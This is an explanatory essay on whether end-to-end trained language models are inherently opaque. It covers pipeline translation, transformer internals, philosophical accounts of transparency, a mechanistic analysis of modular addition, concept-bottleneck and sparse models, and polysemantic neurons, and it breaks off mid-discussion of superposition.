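# Are end-to-end trained language models inherently opaque? What input perturbation, embedding analysis and probing can explain

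## What is end-to-end training, and what is meant by a black box?

End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a machine learning system together, using a single signal, the error at the system's final output. Nobody prescribes what the steps in between should mean. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained this way. Many people call them black boxes because text goes in and text comes out, but no person chose the billions of numbers in between. Much of the older language software was a pipeline, a chain of separately built stages whose intermediate results have meanings that people chose.

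### From pipelines to single networks

*Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020) illustrates end-to-end learning with machine translation, which adopted it within a few years. Before that, statistical translation had dominated for decades, usually in a "phrase-based" form. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes a typical design.

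The builder starts from a large collection of sentences with their translations. One program produces a word alignment, a record of which foreign word corresponds to which English word. It does this in both directions, and a set of rules reconciles the two results. Another program then collects short runs of words that align only with each other and stores these pairs in a phrase table. Each pair gets a probability by plain counting: the number of times the pair occurred, divided by the number of times its English half occurred with any foreign counterpart. A separate language model scores how fluent a stretch of English is, judging each word by the two before it, and a reordering model scores how far phrases have moved. To translate a foreign sentence *f*, the system searches for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

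p(*f* | *e*) × p_LM(*e*) × ω^length(*e*)

The phrase table and the reordering model supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second. The constant ω, usually a little above 1, keeps the output from being too short. When such a system produces a strange word, an engineer can look up the phrase pair responsible and see its count.

The entries in a phrase table have meanings, but many are not grammatical phrases. Koehn and colleagues give "house the" as an example. When they kept only grammatical phrases, they lost over 80% of the pairs and the translations got worse. German "es gibt" (literally "it gives") means "there is", though neither is a grammatical unit. The tables also grew too large for anyone to read in full, although each entry was readable. One phrase-based system in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) had 516 million entries.

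Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced all these stages with one neural network. They trained it on English sentences and their French translations, totaling 348 million words, adjusting it to make the correct translation more probable. For each French word it produces, the network computes a set of weights over the English words. This mechanism resembles word alignment and is now known as attention. They gave the network no alignments to copy, and used the translation error to train the attention component together with the rest of the network.

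On the whole test set, the network still scored lower than Moses, the standard phrase-based system, with 28.45 against 33.30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On sentences made up only of words in its vocabulary, it scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 against 35.63. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reports that Google and the translation company Systran had deployed neural systems by 2017. It also claims, without testing this, that neural systems are much less interpretable, and that the reason for a particular word choice is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

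### Inside a language model

Given some text, a neural language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A chatbot writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. We can follow one as it processes the words "The keys to the cabinet", treating each word as one token.

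First the model looks up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers, or vector, for every entry in its vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. According to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the table in a small model has about 50,000 entries of about 768 numbers each. At this point the vector for "keys" is the same whether the text is about cabinets or pianos.

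The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to each vector. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which leaves out some technical steps, the update is

hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

Here hᵢˡ is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, the list of numbers the model holds for that token at that depth. The term aᵢˡ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and fᵢˡ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward network's units are its neurons, and each has a single number as its activation. A hidden state is a running total that starts as the token's embedding. By the last layer, the hidden state for "cabinet" has to contain whatever the model needs to predict the next word, including anything that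 matters about "keys".

At the end, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by one more matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the model works correctly, "are" has a higher probability than "is".

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in these tables and matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas the model computes hidden states and activations anew for each text. During training, the model predicts the next token at each point in a huge body of writing, and an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would have made the true next token more probable. This process uses no labels such as "plural" or "subject".

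According to its published description, *Kimi K3*, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers, 7,168 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. Five tokens passing through all 93 layers produce over three million hidden-state numbers before the model predicts the sixth.

### The keys to the cabinet

The full sentence, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject in number. The subject here is "keys", so the verb must be "are", even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it can lead to the wrong verb form. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*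 (2023) recounts a 1991 experiment in which people asked to continue "the key to the cabinets" often produced "are".

To get the verb right, a model can encode that "keys" is plural, retain that information over the next three words, and match the verb to the right noun. It could also take a shortcut and match the verb to the most recent noun. Linzen and colleagues found that shortcuts usually work in ordinary text. A network given only the nouns of a Wikipedia sentence, in order, predicted the number of the verb correctly about 95% of the time. Shortcuts become unreliable when a sentence contains attractors. A large Google language model, among the best of its day, chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of their sentences with one attractor.

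Newer models do far better. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the words agree, and counted how often the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. On English, the largest models of six open families got between 96% and 99.5% of the pairs right, though the pairs include sentences with and without attractors. Researchers still use such sentences. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) use "The man near the cabinet is/are" to study how a model arrives at the verb form. These sentences suit that purpose because the choice is between two words, the right answer is beyond dispute, and the obvious wrong method is known in advance.

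### Access and understanding

The term "black box" conflates two complaints, that a person cannot look inside the model and that a person can look but does not understand what is there. Henry (2026) draws this distinction in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by an amateur researcher, after a talk in which a speaker told the audience that "AIs are black boxes" because no one fully understands them. Henry agreed that no one fully understands them but objected to the label.

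Access to a model's internals depends on who holds its weights. Companies offer models such as Claude and GPT only through an interface that accepts and returns text (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), while anyone may download and run an "open-weight" model such as Kimi. Users of a closed model cannot see its hidden states, but the company's own staff can record all of them. On an index of model capability from September 1, 2026, reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four open. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, so outsiders can inspect models nearly as capable as the best. These limits on access have little to do with end-to-end training, since a company could hide an old-fashioned phrase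 table behind the same kind of interface.

People can have full access to a model and still object that they don't understand it. Henry compares this to the study of a worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

This complaint also led language researchers to study how neural models work. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) trace it to a contrast with earlier systems. Engineers defined the features those systems used, such as word endings, parts of speech or grammatical relations, and could in principle see how much importance a system gave to each, though some of the older statistical methods were also hard to interpret. End-to-end networks performed better but had no predefined features to inspect. Researchers therefore looked for the familiar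 concepts inside the networks, to find out whether training had produced something like them without anyone specifying them.

Researchers were studying what neural networks learn long before the current models. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned English past tenses, and they shrank one version to eight input and eight output units so that they could describe it exhaustively. A few years later Elman trained networks to predict the next item in artificial sentences and found that they learned number agreement. By October 2018 interest had grown enough to support a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, which drew 75 submissions. In their report on the workshop, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) explain that the work was motivated by gains in accuracy that had typically made systems harder to understand.

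### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation here is an understandable account of why a model gave a particular output or how it handles a whole class of inputs. It is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked small language models (14 million to 410 million parameters) through training. At first the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", apparently because "is" is more common. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, and only later improved on all types of sentence. A model in any of these phases would tend to choose "is" in "The key to the cabinet is on the table", so an observer could plausibly but wrongly attribute an early model's choice to the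 singular subject.

"The keys to the cabinet" is a better test, because both shortcuts lead to "is" and a model must avoid them to produce "are". A correct "are" still does not prove that the model has found the subject, because agreeing with the first noun in the sentence would give the same result. Linzen and colleagues also used pairs that separate these possibilities, such as "The toys of the boy", where the next verb belongs to "toys", and "The toys that the boy", where it belongs to "boy".

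Translation has a longer history. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their network's attention weights on the English words for each French word it produced. For "European Economic Area", the weights jump ahead to "Area" when the network writes "zone", then move back through "Economic" and "European", much as a bilingual reader would. They remarked that such alignments "agree well with our intuition", which is a statement about plausibility. Koehn and Knowles later found that attention can diverge dramatically from word alignment, and suggested that it has a broader role. For instance, when translating a verb, the network may also attend to the verb's subject. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used another method to extract readable alignments from neural translators, and for some systems these were better than those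 from a standard alignment program.

All of these comparisons measure how closely something inside the network resembles an alignment that people would recognise. They don't show whether the translation depended on it. To find out, a researcher has to change something and see whether the output changes. Boguraev and colleagues give this as the reason the field turned to interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's internal states.

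Researchers can study how a model handles the cabinet sentence with three families of methods. With perturbation, a researcher changes the input, say from "keys" to "key", and checks whether the model's preference moves from "are" to "is". With embedding analysis, the researcher compares vectors, for instance to see whether "keys" lies closer to other plural nouns than to "cabinet". With probing, the researcher trains a small classifier to predict, from the hidden state at "cabinet" alone, whether the subject was singular or plural.

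## Does end-to-end training make a system opaque by definition?

Some people hold that a system trained end to end cannot be transparent, whatever anyone later finds inside it. The argument needs no experiments and has four steps:

1. End-to-end training fixes only what goes into the system and what should come out.
2. So none of the quantities in between has a meaning by design.
3. A transparent system is one whose intermediate quantities have meanings by design.
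4. So a system trained end to end is not transparent.

A phrase table passes this test because engineers decided that each entry should hold a pair of phrases and a probability. Nobody decided what the numbers in a language model's hidden state for "cabinet" should stand for, so the hidden state fails.

### Who makes the argument

Few authors set out all four steps of the argument, but parts of it are common. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, describes neural networks as "by their nature, black boxes". Landgrebe and Smith wrote that networks are opaque because "there is no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes". Søgaard (2024) quotes this line in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* in order to dispute it. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, similarly complains that a programmer can call a variable "last_character_typed", while a network's developers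 can identify a value only by its location, as node *i* of layer *j*. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) comes closest to a formal version, reasoning that variables inside a network typically lack any interpretation, so networks usually lack a complete one. "Typically" and "usually" make this a generalization, which is too weak to show that networks are opaque by definition.

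Researchers on self-driving cars have linked opacity to end-to-end training itself. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) warns that in a model trained end to end "there are no intermediate results for diagnosis purposes". Every layer does produce numbers that a researcher can record, but they have no labels. The network in the same study has extra outputs partway through, each with its own training error, and the whole system is still trained together. Designers can therefore assign meanings to chosen points in a jointly trained network, and the argument applies only where the final error is the only training signal.

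Some people in the field don't consider neural networks opaque by definition. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, acknowledges that people generally cannot explain how a network's arithmetic produces its behavior, but calls this "not a necessary or defining property" of neural networks.

### What the words "by design" do

The argument is valid and its description of end-to-end training is fair, but the words "by design" in its definition of transparency are a problem. Without them, a system is transparent if its intermediate quantities have meanings that people can state. The conclusion would then need a further premise, that a quantity has no meaning unless somebody gave it one. That premise is false in general, because anatomists can say what each valve in the human heart does even though nobody designed it.

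The definition also makes transparency depend on a system's history. Søgaard imagines a network that reaches a certain state through training, and a second network whose random starting weights happen to be exactly the same. This is very unlikely but possible, and because the networks are identical, a person could understand one exactly as well as the other. If an engineer typed in those same weights by hand, with a purpose in mind for each, the engineer's copy would count as transparent under the "by design" definition and the trained original would not, though both compute the same things in the same way.

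People can use the word this way. But then "end-to-end systems are not transparent" only describes how someone built the system, not whether anyone can understand it.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated three ideas.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This kind of transparency depends on size. Large language models are far too big for it. Reading out the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, at one per second, would take about 89,000 years. Old pipelines can be too big as well. At the same pace, a phrase table with 516 million entries would take over 16 years. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently simulatable, since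 a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This comes closest to the "by design" definition, and end-to-end networks don't come with such explanations. However, Lipton's wording doesn't specify who must provide the explanations or when, so a researcher could do it after training. The requirement also rules out some carefully built systems, because the inputs must make sense too, and engineers often give linear models heavily processed inputs.

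*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution for linear models, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Deep networks are therefore less transparent in this sense. End-to-end training can't be the reason, because a linear model also learns only from the error at its output. "Transparent" is not always used this way, however. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training of deep networks transparent because students in a first course often program it themselves, and reserves "opaque" for the trained model.

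### Humphreys on opacity to a person

Many later authors use a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system. The same network can be opaque to its users and less so to its developers, or stop being opaque to someone who studies it, so no fact about training could establish that it is opaque to everyone.

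Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. This seems closer to what a defender of the claim wants. But Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that "impossible" here means impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. Humphreys also judged simulations essentially opaque even though scientists had programmed them, because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

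Humphreys came closer to the worry about meaning in later work on machine learning with Ramón Alvarado. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that they described representations whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts" and asked whether some of them might be permanently unknowable. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado 2021) argues that some opacity does not arise from any limitation of the person. If so, some opacity belongs to the system after all. But Alvarado finds such cases in simulations as well as in machine learning, which again suggests that end-to-end training is not the source.

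### Creel on algorithm, code and run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks that both Humphreys and Lipton put too much weight on following a calculation step by step. Someone might trace the one path through a program that leads straight to an error message and understand nothing else about it. Creel instead asks what a person knows about the system:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
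- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, for example, and nobody would discover that by reading the code.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone with a language model's weights has much of the third, since they can record every number the model computes. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio meant this when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee, "It's not a black box. It's a complex box" (testimony on openparliament.ca). *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) also describes deep networks as "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense.

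That kind of access is of little use by itself. Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single giant function, but that this would be useless as an explanation of its behavior. People would still lack functional transparency. Creel agrees that we lack it for deep networks, but qualifies the point by saying that it would be unclear why a network had classified an image correctly "without further analysis". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) cites Creel for the much stronger claim that it is "impossible to identify the high-level logical rules" such models follow. Identifying the rules of even one such network is enough to refute that claim.

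### Counterexamples in both directions

Søgaard proposes a test for what makes systems opaque. Take a small model that everybody finds transparent, such as a short decision tree, add one property that deep networks have, and see whether people can still explain its outputs. They cannot do so for a tree with a million branches, so size alone is enough to make a model opaque. Søgaard then adds parts with no predefined meaning, the property the "by design" argument relies on. Standard clustering methods sort data into groups that nobody named in advance, yet people generally regard small models of this kind as transparent, so a lack of predefined meaning is not enough to make a model opaque. Søgaard admits to having no proof that size is the only source of opacity, and the test depends on intuitions about what counts as easy to follow.

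A system can also be opaque when all its features have clear labels. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an article for KDnuggets, Lipton considers a logistic regression that predicts diabetes from thousands of features of a patient by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. People chose every feature and know what it means. But if the evidence is spread over all of them, an explanation that names the three or four largest contributions leaves out most of what the model did. Single weights can also mislead. One would expect sugar intake to raise the predicted risk, but if the features also include blood glucose, a far better predictor, training shifts the weight to glucose. A feature that should raise the predicted risk may even end up lowering it.

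Climate models can be opaque without any training. Creel describes how scientists assemble them from separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, then add local fixes, or "kludges", that have no theoretical motive and serve only to keep the combined model working. After enough of these fixes, even competent programmers cannot say what algorithm they have built. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines interpretability broadly enough to include the source code of the Linux operating system, while granting that a developer might find the code overwhelming.

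In the other direction, a logistic regression with few features is a system trained end to end that anyone can read. Suppose we want to predict whether the next verb will be "are" or "is" from two facts about the text so far. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the first noun is plural and 0 if it is singular, and let *x*₂ be the same for the last noun. The model computes

p(are) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

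Training adjusts *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ together, using only the error in the final probability. Suppose it sets them to −2.5, 4 and 1. For "The keys to the cabinet", *z* is 1.5 and the probability of "are" is 0.82. For "The key to the cabinets", *z* is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. Anyone can see from the weights that the model relies mainly on the first noun, although nobody programmed it to.

A defender can fairly object that this model has almost no steps between input and output, and that people picked its inputs. Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature past-tense network is only a slightly stronger counterexample. According to Belinkov and Glass, they could examine how particular rules showed up in its weights. But eight inputs and eight outputs allow only 64 direct connections, so it isn't very surprising that two people could account for all of them. A convincing counterexample would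 be a transformer, with embeddings, attention and neurons, whose algorithm nobody knew before training.

### A transformer that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was addition modulo 113, where the numbers start again at 0 after 112, much like the hours on a clock. So 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The network had one layer, with vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads (attention components that work side by side) and 512 neurons, for a total of roughly 226,000 weights. It received the two numbers as arbitrary tokens, with no indication that 20 comes after 19.

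The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized them and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. People call this delayed improvement "grokking". The network had evidently found some general method, although its training signal consisted only of the right answers and a penalty on large weights.

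The method turned out to use trigonometry with a few fixed frequencies *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number. It proceeds as follows.

1. The embedding table turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Each step from one number to the next moves the point by *k*/113 of a full turn.

2. The attention and feed-forward parts combine the points for *a* and *b* into the point for their sum, using identities from school trigonometry:

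   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Adding the numbers now means adding two angles. The sum wraps around at 113 automatically, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

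This reaches its maximum of 1 only if *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, that is, if *c* is correct.

4. The network adds up these scores over five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The last step breaks the near-ties that a single frequency produces. For 100 + 20 with *k* = 14 alone, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the score for 7 rises to 5 and the score for 15 rises only to about 1.4, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

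Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding table. Only six frequencies had any appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency described the neuron well. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output did serious damage, while removing everything else reduced the error. When they deleted only the ten directions in the neurons' combined output that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing. The explanation is therefore faithful as well as plausible. It is not perfect, because it leaves 79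 neurons without a good formula and the summed cosines account for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

No one designed the quantities in this network to have a meaning. Researchers found the meanings afterwards, and in Creel's terms they gained functional transparency and much of the structural kind. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a different kind of network, which does the addition on images of the numbers, uses the same trigonometric identities.

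### The reply from scale

Someone who believes end-to-end systems are opaque can accept all this and still say it proves very little about language models. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every input it would ever receive, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has about 10²⁶ possible inputs of just five tokens. They also studied one narrow task that mathematicians understand completely and that a single mechanism could solve, and the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. They acknowledge that larger models use more and larger mechanisms for much harder tasks, and that progress on those models would seem to require automation.

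End-to-end training does not guarantee that a network will have readable parts, and later work on modular arithmetic supports this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism for the same task. Some simple networks without attention use every available frequency, while a transformer uses only a handful. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another, even when both give the same answers.

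A poor choice of analysis can make a network look opaque. Networks also learn multiplication modulo a prime, but their insides used to look like a jumble of all frequencies at once, which researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the analysis. Apart from 0, the numbers modulo a prime are all powers of a single number, so multiplying them means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis sorted the numbers by exponent, the network's embeddings became sparse and its neurons fell into tidy groups, because the network was again doing addition on a circle. This gives some reason to hope that other networks that look unreadable can be understood with the right description. But the right description here was well-known mathematics, and there may be nothing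 as convenient for human language.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls interpretability a "definite advantage" of the engineered intermediate steps in pipeline systems. If a car plans its path as a series of points on the road and then swerves, an engineer can check the points to see whether the planning or the steering went wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related argument for building interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high.

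The reply is right about the effort involved and the lack of guarantees, but it no longer defends the original claim. A hand-built system with trillions of parts would also be too big to understand, and having no guarantee that a trained model's parts will be readable doesn't mean they will be unreadable. On Søgaard's account, making a large model understandable requires summarizing it, and a shorter summary tends to be less faithful. For the addition network, five frequencies summarize roughly 226,000 weights with very little loss. The real disagreement is over how much a summary of a language model would have to leave out, and nobody can work that out from how the model was trained.

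### What is left of the claim

In a system trained end to end, nobody specifies what the intermediate quantities mean, so people have to discover it. This is a real disadvantage. Discovery takes skill and time, may fail, and may have to begin again with the next model. Anyone who claims that a hidden state encodes whether the subject is singular or plural has to show it, whereas the builder of a pipeline can at least point to the specification.

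However, even a designer's account of what each part of a system does needs checking. Creel describes a team of cosmologists who computed the same quantity with two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that the field had not known about. People had written every function in those packages and named it for what it was supposed to do. What a part was designed to do is a very good first guess about what it does, and researchers can test that guess in much the same way as a guess about a neuron.

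"Inherently opaque" would mean that no investigation could ever succeed, by anyone, with any tools. The addition network shows that this isn't true of every end-to-end trained network. The weaker claim allows opacity to vary between networks, between parts of the same network, and over time. Dobson (2023), in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks*, suspects that talk of black boxes will fade as methods of examination improve. Whether that is happening for language models depends on what researchers have found in them.

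## How readable are large language models in practice?

Developers could train networks whose parts have meanings from the start, so that people wouldn't have to discover those meanings afterward. Some language models have been built this way, but they are somewhat less capable. Nearly everyone uses ordinary models, and in late 2026 researchers argued in public about how readable those already are.

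### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2019) made the best-known case against relying on explanations of black box models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin mainly criticizes explanations added afterwards, which often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first on every input, nobody would need the first. So the second model must be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it doesn't know where. For example, an explanation that agrees with a model on 90% of defendants misdescribes the model on the other 10%.

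Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than a hundred pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. A list of three rules does about as well. The list predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. Rudin thinks such lists should often exist, because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

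This works best when the data are in a table whose columns already mean something, such as age and prior offenses. Nobody has a short list of rules that can continue a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet", let alone write an essay. For language, Rudin's advice means constraining a large network during training so that people can read some of its steps.

The argument against explanations is also weaker when the explanation describes a mechanism. For example, the short explanation of the network that adds numbers using rotations around a circle was very nearly right, although Nanda and colleagues had to test how accurate it was.

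### A layer of named concepts

One way to constrain a network is a concept layer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen, Tang and colleagues (2020) split an image classifier in two. The first part looks at a photograph of a bird and outputs one number for each concept on a list, such as the color of the wing or the shape of the beak. The second part sees only these numbers and names the species. In one version, training adjusts both parts together to lower

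total error = task error + λ × concept error

The task error measures how wrong the predicted species is. The concept error measures how far the intermediate numbers are from labels that people supplied, and λ sets how much weight the concept error gets. When λ is zero, the model is trained end to end as usual, and the intermediate numbers could represent anything. When λ is large, the numbers stay close to the labels, but the classifier gets more species wrong if the list of labelled concepts leaves out something important.

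A user of such a classifier can see which concepts led to the predicted species and correct them. If the first part labels a black wing as brown, the user can change that number, and the second part predicts the species again from the corrected number.

Unfortunately, a concept's score can also encode information unrelated to the concept. Suppose a language model has a concept layer with a single concept, "the subject is plural", and that its predictions would also benefit from knowing whether the text is formal. The first part could output 0.97 for a plural subject in a formal text and 0.91 for one in a casual text, both of which count as "plural". A common formula for the concept error, −ln(*p*), gives 0.03 and 0.09, so with λ at 1, encoding the style this way adds about 0.06 to the total error. Training will favor doing so if knowing the style lowers the task error by more than that. Anyone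 reading the layer would then see that the subject is plural but miss the information about style. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.

Forcing each concept to be exactly 0 or 1 greatly limits how much information can leak. But accuracy falls unless people have identified every concept the task needs, which nobody could do for language.

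The startup Guide Labs tried to get around this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model released in February 2026. According to the company's announcement, its concept layer has about 33,000 concepts named in advance, about 100,000 more discovered during training, and a remainder for whatever fits neither group. Their contributions add up to the scores for the next token. A user can therefore list how much each concept contributed to a word, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining the model. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reported results in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much text. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, told TechCrunch that the model reaches about 90% of the capability of existing models.

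That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of seeing which concepts produced a word. However, the discovered concepts have no predefined meaning, so people must work out what they stand for, as they would in any other network. The layers that compute the concepts are also an ordinary transformer. If Steerling-8B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", the concept layer might show that "plural" contributed a lot, but not how the model got "plural" from "keys" rather than "singular" from "cabinet".

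### Models with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the computation itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance, and they called what remained a circuit.

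One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this is small enough to describe in full:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
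3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching mark.

A model that completes the cabinet sentence must similarly find "keys" and carry its grammatical number forward to the verb's position. Gao and colleagues found circuits that were, on the tasks they studied, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same capability, a much larger increase than a concept layer requires. The researchers also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has at least tens of thousands of times as many parameters. Gao told MIT Technology Review that the model was at most as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018. These transformers show that a language model can have an algorithm people can follow, but nobody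 has shown this for a capable model.

### Neurons with several meanings

In an ordinary model, the natural place to start is a single neuron. A researcher collects the passages where its activation is highest and looks for what they have in common. This method used to work poorly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two attempts from 2023. Raters who studied a small one-layer language model gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, meaning they could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

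Many of these neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. A well-known example comes from the image network InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether a subject is plural. The simplest case has two neurons and three features. The two activations are coordinates in a plane, and each feature gets a direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

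- plural subject: (1, 0)
- legal text: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

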